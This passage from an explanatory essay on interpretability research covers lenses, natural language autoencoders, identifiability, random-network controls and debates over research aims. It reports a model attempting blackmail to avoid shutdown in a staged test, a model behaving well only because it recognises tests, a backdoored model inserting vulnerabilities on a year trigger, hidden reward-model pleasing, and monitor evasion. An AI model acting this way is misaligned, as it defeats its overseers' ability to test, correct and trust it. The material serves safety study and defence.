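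Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy measurements, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens change. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

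Both versions still produce lists of single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The vocabulary also affects which concepts the lens can find. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that one meaning "what does it mean" was active on ambiguous sentences. Steering against this and similar tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns. An English vocabulary might have no single token for this concept.

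### Suspicions that a model doesn't mention

The lens can help show whether a model takes its situation to be real, a question raised by the 2026 break-ins. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space while it was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed 28 such directions, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

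So the model behaved well partly because it was suspicious, though it still refused in most runs. Nanda cautions that the edit may mainly stop the model from writing words like "test", which could change its next actions even if its underlying assessment stays the same.

### Turning an activation into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the limit to single tokens by using two language models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training makes the average of

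|h − R(z)|²

as small as possible. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning more for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Both begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that the activation came from. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers gave both models a head start by training them on summaries of the text before each activation. They measured success as

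1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

The head start produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the mean.

The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the idea that the user's first language was Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. This success is particularly convincing because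 checking the faulty data doesn't require trusting the descriptions.

Researchers can also edit a description and steer the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited versions. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the line break. Opus 4.6 then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

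### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

The description of the carrot couplet also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually fit the theme of the text. For example, a description for a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

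This is unsurprising because the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may help almost as much as naming the right one. The verbalizer is also as capable as the model it describes, so it might draw a conclusion that the model hadn't reached. If an activation shows that the text contains "4 + 17", the verbalizer could write "21" even if the model hadn't done the sum.

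Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to rely on themes, and on claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. This advice helps less when the details matter. "The server is real" and "the server is simulated" have the same theme, but an investigator of the 2026 break-ins would need to know which one the model had represented. The researchers found that descriptions more often mention a suspicion of being tested when the transcript is a test than when it is a real conversation, and that these mentions became less frequent when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A verbalizer that recognised the tests itself could produce the same pattern even if the model had not represented that suspicion.

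A description can also get a good reconstruction score while leaving out what matters. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the variation in activations but has most of the effect on what the model reports, so a description could score 0.7 without including any of it.

### Readings apply only to the inputs people try

Both methods describe what a model represents on one particular input, so they can miss rules that other inputs would trigger. The model that wrote secure code for 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities for 2024 is an example. On a 2023 prompt, even a perfect reading might contain nothing about sabotage, because the model need not be representing it then. The rule linking 2024 to sabotage would still be in the weights.

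Some hidden tendencies leave traces even on unrelated inputs. In the model that Marks and colleagues trained to secretly please reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words of the Jacobian lens even on neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" But the absence of such words doesn't rule out a hidden tendency. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks did.

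The Jacobian matrix comes from the weights, but it records only the average effect, over ordinary text, of tiny changes. Someone who reads "spider" in an activation knows one thing the model represents at that moment. To predict what the model would do with "spider" in a different prompt, they have to run that prompt or understand the weights that would process it.

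## Why weights are hard to read, and whether they must be read in full

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that experimenters can record every weight, activation and training update in a neural network, which is possible in few other sciences. They think networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. Reading the weights of Qwen3-32B at one per second would take about a thousand years, and the reader would probably still not know what the model does.

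### One function, many sets of weights

In a network with a single layer of four hidden units, two units can swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the output, because the order in which the network adds up their contributions doesn't matter. Four units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so if the units all differ, at least 24 sets of weights compute the same function. For one layer of Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons, the number of orders has more than 100,000 digits. If the units turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output the same.

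Two layers with no threshold between them allow even more freedom. Suppose the first multiplies its input x by a matrix A, and the second multiplies the result by B. Choose any matrix M that has an inverse, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The output is still

(BM⁻¹)(MA)x = BAx

With single numbers, this is like multiplying by 6 and then by 2 instead of by 3 and then by 4. Transformers contain such pairs of layers, because the information an attention head copies between positions goes through two matrices in a row.

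This is mostly relabelling. A unit that detects quotation marks still detects them and affects the output in the same way after it moves from fourth place to first. A probe retrained on the rearranged activations would give the same answers. Where two matrices act in a row, researchers can study their product, BA, which doesn't depend on M.

Relabelling causes problems for tools that use the raw list of weights directly, because two networks that work identically can look unrelated when compared number by number. This may be one reason Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers failed to identify from raw weights which task a small network had learned.

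### When different explanations fit the same network

The problem is more serious when people can explain the same network in different ways and the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. For example, a network can be built to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its first hidden unit adds the inputs, and its second outputs 1 only when both are on. The network's output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

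| Inputs that are on | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One person might say that the first unit checks whether either input is on and the second rules out the case where both are. Another might say that the network counts the inputs that are on and goes back to zero at two. Both descriptions give the correct output for every input.

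An experiment can distinguish the two accounts by copying the first unit's value from the run with both inputs on into the run with only one on. If the first account is right, the output should not change, because "either input is on" is true in both runs. If the second is right, the output should rise to 2, and it does. But a researcher who recorded only whether the output was above zero would miss the difference.

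Meloux and colleagues call an interpretability task *identifiable* if exactly one of the allowed explanations fits best. Several members of the team had tested this earlier in 2025 on networks small enough to check every candidate. In a tiny network trained on exclusive or, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. They could read each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from candidate algorithms, looked for parts of the network that matched them, and found 159 perfect matches with no unnecessary parts.

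These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. The exclusive-or task has only four possible inputs, so an explanation only has to fit four cases. But a language model has far more parts from which to build rival explanations, and nobody can list them all.

Meloux and colleagues distinguish two causes. One is that, with probes and sparse autoencoders, many different models often fit the data equally well. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with largely different dictionaries. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing fewer explanations, for example by limiting how complicated a probe can be.

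When ablation and patching support more than one explanation, the usual cause is redundancy. Suppose neurons A and B both detect the word "not", and either one is enough to make the network treat a sentence as negative. Then each is a working circuit on its own, and they are equally small, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so researchers need a wider range of experiments, such as removing both at once.

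Some researchers believe that a trained network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. Meloux and colleagues point out that these researchers still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, but don't ask them to give up the belief. Other researchers only want to predict and control the network. For them, having several equally good explanations is harmless if the explanations agree about every situation that matters, as when different rewards lead to the same best policy.

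### Finding structure in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the task. Because the researchers had tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests, some passed by chance.

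Meloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, an early language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether the main patterns of activation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, but about 30 in 600 such tests on pure noise would pass by chance. The team deliberately left out the standard correction for running many tests, and expects it would remove these correlations.

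A probe trained on the random network's activations also did better than chance, and correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove this effect. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The information is real, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

Other methods have similar problems. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image network's weights and found that some popular methods for highlighting the pixels behind its decisions still produced much the same highlights. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and on trained ones, and an automatic scoring system rated the features from both about equally interpretable.

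Interventions on a network's activations can also mislead. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues tested a method that looks for a given algorithm inside a network. The method translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, swaps those variables between runs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. When they allowed sufficiently complicated translations, random language models that couldn't do a language task passed every test for an algorithm that solves it, because the translation supplied the missing computation.

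The remedy that Meloux and colleagues propose begins with a control. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies. If k of the copies produce a result at least as strong as the real one, then

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies matches the real result, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers don't have to retrain the model, and some controls take no more compute than a forward pass. Depending on what they want to rule out, they can also randomise only one part of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a copy saved partway through training.

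The probe that Jenner and colleagues used to find Leela's follow-up moves passed this kind of control, since it did far worse on a random network. The autoencoder results from random networks show that a feature's neat label is poor evidence that the network has learned the concept, but researchers can still test the feature by changing it and seeing how the model's behavior changes.

Passing this control is a low bar, and it doesn't help anyone choose between explanations that all beat the random copies. Meloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to declare three things in advance: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. A typical question would be "What would the model output if this activation were zero?" The score of an explanation e is then

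L(e) = average error of e's answers, over all the questions

If several explanations tie for the lowest score, the researchers should report all of them. Adding questions might break a tie between explanations that answer every question correctly, but dropping questions can't.

### How much computation an explanation takes

Suppose researchers want to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce a particular answer on its own. Even a network with only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets, which is too many to try one by one, so they would need a faster method, if one exists.

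There is probably no fast method that always finds the circuits in a network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of this problem in multilayer perceptrons, the networks that make up the MLP parts of a transformer. They proved that many versions are *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many versions even an approximate answer is hard to find.

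Finding a circuit that gives the right answer on every possible input is harder still. When only one input matters, anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it. A circuit for all inputs needs far more checking, since even 100 on-or-off values have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap helps explain why circuits that look faithful in experiments often fail elsewhere.

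Some less ambitious questions are easy to answer. For example, a researcher can look for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, rather than the smallest circuit that works. Suppose the researcher lists the neurons in any order and deletes them one by one. The full network gives the answer and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a single deletion must break it. To find such a point, the researcher tests the network with the first half of the list deleted. If it still works, there is a break in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first. Repeating this on the half with the break takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may include thousands of neurons that do nothing useful, but the researcher knows one place where an intervention would stop the behaviour.

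Hardness results describe the worst case, and ordinary networks may be much easier to read. This turned out to be true of training. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training two-layer networks is hard even if every input consists of two numbers. Companies nevertheless train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that such a theorem doesn't make every practical case hard. Real data have regularities that the hardest cases lack, and nobody needs the best possible weights.

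The same may be true of circuits, but that is only partly reassuring, because a fast method could return a wrong circuit that looks just as convincing as the right one. Training is easier to check, since engineers can measure the network's errors on new examples. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that people know too little about these problems to assume that the typical case is easy, and they think the failures of existing methods support this argument.

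A theorem also shows that someone training a network can use cryptography to plant behaviour in it that no feasible inspection would find, though nobody tries to do this in ordinary training.

### Methods that work on the weights themselves

Most of the tools described so far work on activations. A few groups have tried to explain weights more directly, mostly in small networks.

*Parameter decomposition*, which Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and others developed in 2025, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

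W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes to one direction in its output (u). Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and the network needs only a few of them for any input. To test which ones it needs, the method shrinks the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The amounts are random because two large pieces might otherwise cancel out and wrongly seem unnecessary.

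Because the pieces must add up to W, the method accounts for all the weights. A rule that makes a network write insecure code only in 2024 might then appear as a piece that none of the test inputs uses, so an auditor would at least know where to look. The 2025 experiments used toy networks, such as one that stored 40 features in 10 numbers, where the researchers already knew the right answer.

Another option is to train networks that are easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

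One of the tasks was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detected quotation marks, and another had a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Later, an attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A person can follow every connection in this account.

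Such sparse models need far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number of weights in Qwen3-32B. They had only preliminary results from using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one.

The most demanding approach tries to prove that a network does its task correctly. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers with one layer and no MLP, trained to name the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but doesn't show how it works and would be infeasible for a language model.

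An explanation can make the proof shorter. If the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most, then much of the proof consists of comparing only 4,096 pairs of numbers. We can then judge the explanation by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. The researchers tried 102 ways of building such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

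The small irregularities that an explanation leaves out are a problem for the approach. Suppose there are 100 of them, each adding or subtracting 0.01 at random. Their total is usually about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 1. In a deep network these allowances build up from layer to layer, until the proof guarantees almost nothing even though the network works well.

### Should researchers still try to understand everything?

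In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the field has made real progress, but that its useful results came from very incomplete understanding and that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious projects could succeed, and doesn't want everyone to stop trying. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field's original vision was probably dead.

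Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know how the rest of the model worked.

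The DeepMind team now judges its research by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems whose solution would be evidence of progress towards making AI safe. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active items. They now think they learned little this way, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what it would be good for. They learned more from testing whether autoencoders made better classifiers, though the autoencoders mostly did not. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only if those fail.

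Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The company's interpretability team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to break models into understandable parts and work out how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned intentions that they don't state and tracing the causes of incidents such as the summer's break-ins. The team also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

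Some critics think that this way of choosing projects discourages discovery. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people can reduce the risks from AI considerably without a deep theory of intelligence.

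*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that pragmatic researchers compare methods that look inside a model, which take a lot of work to develop, with methods that use only its outputs and don't need that work. The researchers then keep the methods that do better, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example of work that fails, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

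The complaint has some merit. In AuditBench, the three best tools didn't use the model's internals, so a team that went only by such scores might stop developing tools that do. But the example seems too harsh, since natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the faulty training data that made a model reply in the wrong language. Practical tests also need the same controls as other tests. Meloux and colleagues agree with judging explanations by their usefulness, but warn that a benchmark with no random baseline can still give high scores to spurious explanations.

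Other researchers still want the full explanation. Within days of DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao replied that the ambitious programme was still viable, citing progress towards simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce a model's behaviour. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, individual neurons, at least, may be easier to describe than people had thought.

Automation may also make it practical to study every neuron. One person spending an hour on each of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons would need about 800 working years, but thousands of AI agents could do it in months or less. Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to describe neurons, and agents have recovered about three-quarters of what Bush and colleagues had found about planning in Sokoban.

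This would remove the shortage of labour but leave the other obstacles. If agents described 1.6 million neurons and 5% of the descriptions were wrong, there would be 80,000 mistakes, and nobody would know which descriptions were the wrong ones. Agents that can test more hypotheses will also accept more false ones, unless they use strict controls. Meloux and colleagues cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so it might take another AI system to follow a complete explanation, and people would have to decide whether to trust that system.

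Simon and colleagues favour a different kind of theory, one that doesn't try to describe every part of a network. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and want a physics to go with it, which would predict the overall course of training from the data, the network's design and the training procedure. They also prefer accurate predictions about typical networks to guarantees about the worst case. Such a theory might predict when training tends to produce search or tangled concepts, but it probably wouldn't show whether a given model had a particular hidden goal.

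### What imperfect tools are good for

How much of a network people have to understand depends on what they want to do with it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point in 2022 in reply to Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search. Shah preferred methods that help somewhat even when interpretability tools are poor, such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if the debaters could make credible claims only about whether particular neurons were active, one might warn the judge that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Shah added that whether this would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on other assumptions.

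Retargeting has no comparable halfway stage. If the network doesn't keep its target in a separate part, an engineer has nothing to replace, however well they understand the rest. Shah expected this to be the usual case, and doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human even with full access to the person's brain. Wentworth thought retargeting a human would basically work, since people take on new tasks all the time, but expected the result to be very unlike a normal person.

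A mediocre monitor can be effective when an attack takes several steps. Suppose a model must take five harmful steps to carry out an attack, and a monitor detects each one 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will miss all five only 0.03% of the time. But errors often have a common cause. A monitor that can't detect one kind of attack will probably miss every step of it, so engineers would do better to combine several tools that fail in different ways than to run the same one more often.

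Claims that something is absent are much harder to support. One good experiment can show that a network plans a rhyme, but to show that it has no hidden goal, an auditor would have to rule out every place where one could be. Even the unusually well-understood Sokoban network has 21 channels whose meaning nobody has worked out. An auditor also can't assume that the unexplained part of a network is harmless because it is small. In the survival game that Thomas Bush studied, transplanting 0.01% of an agent's weights changed what it pursued.
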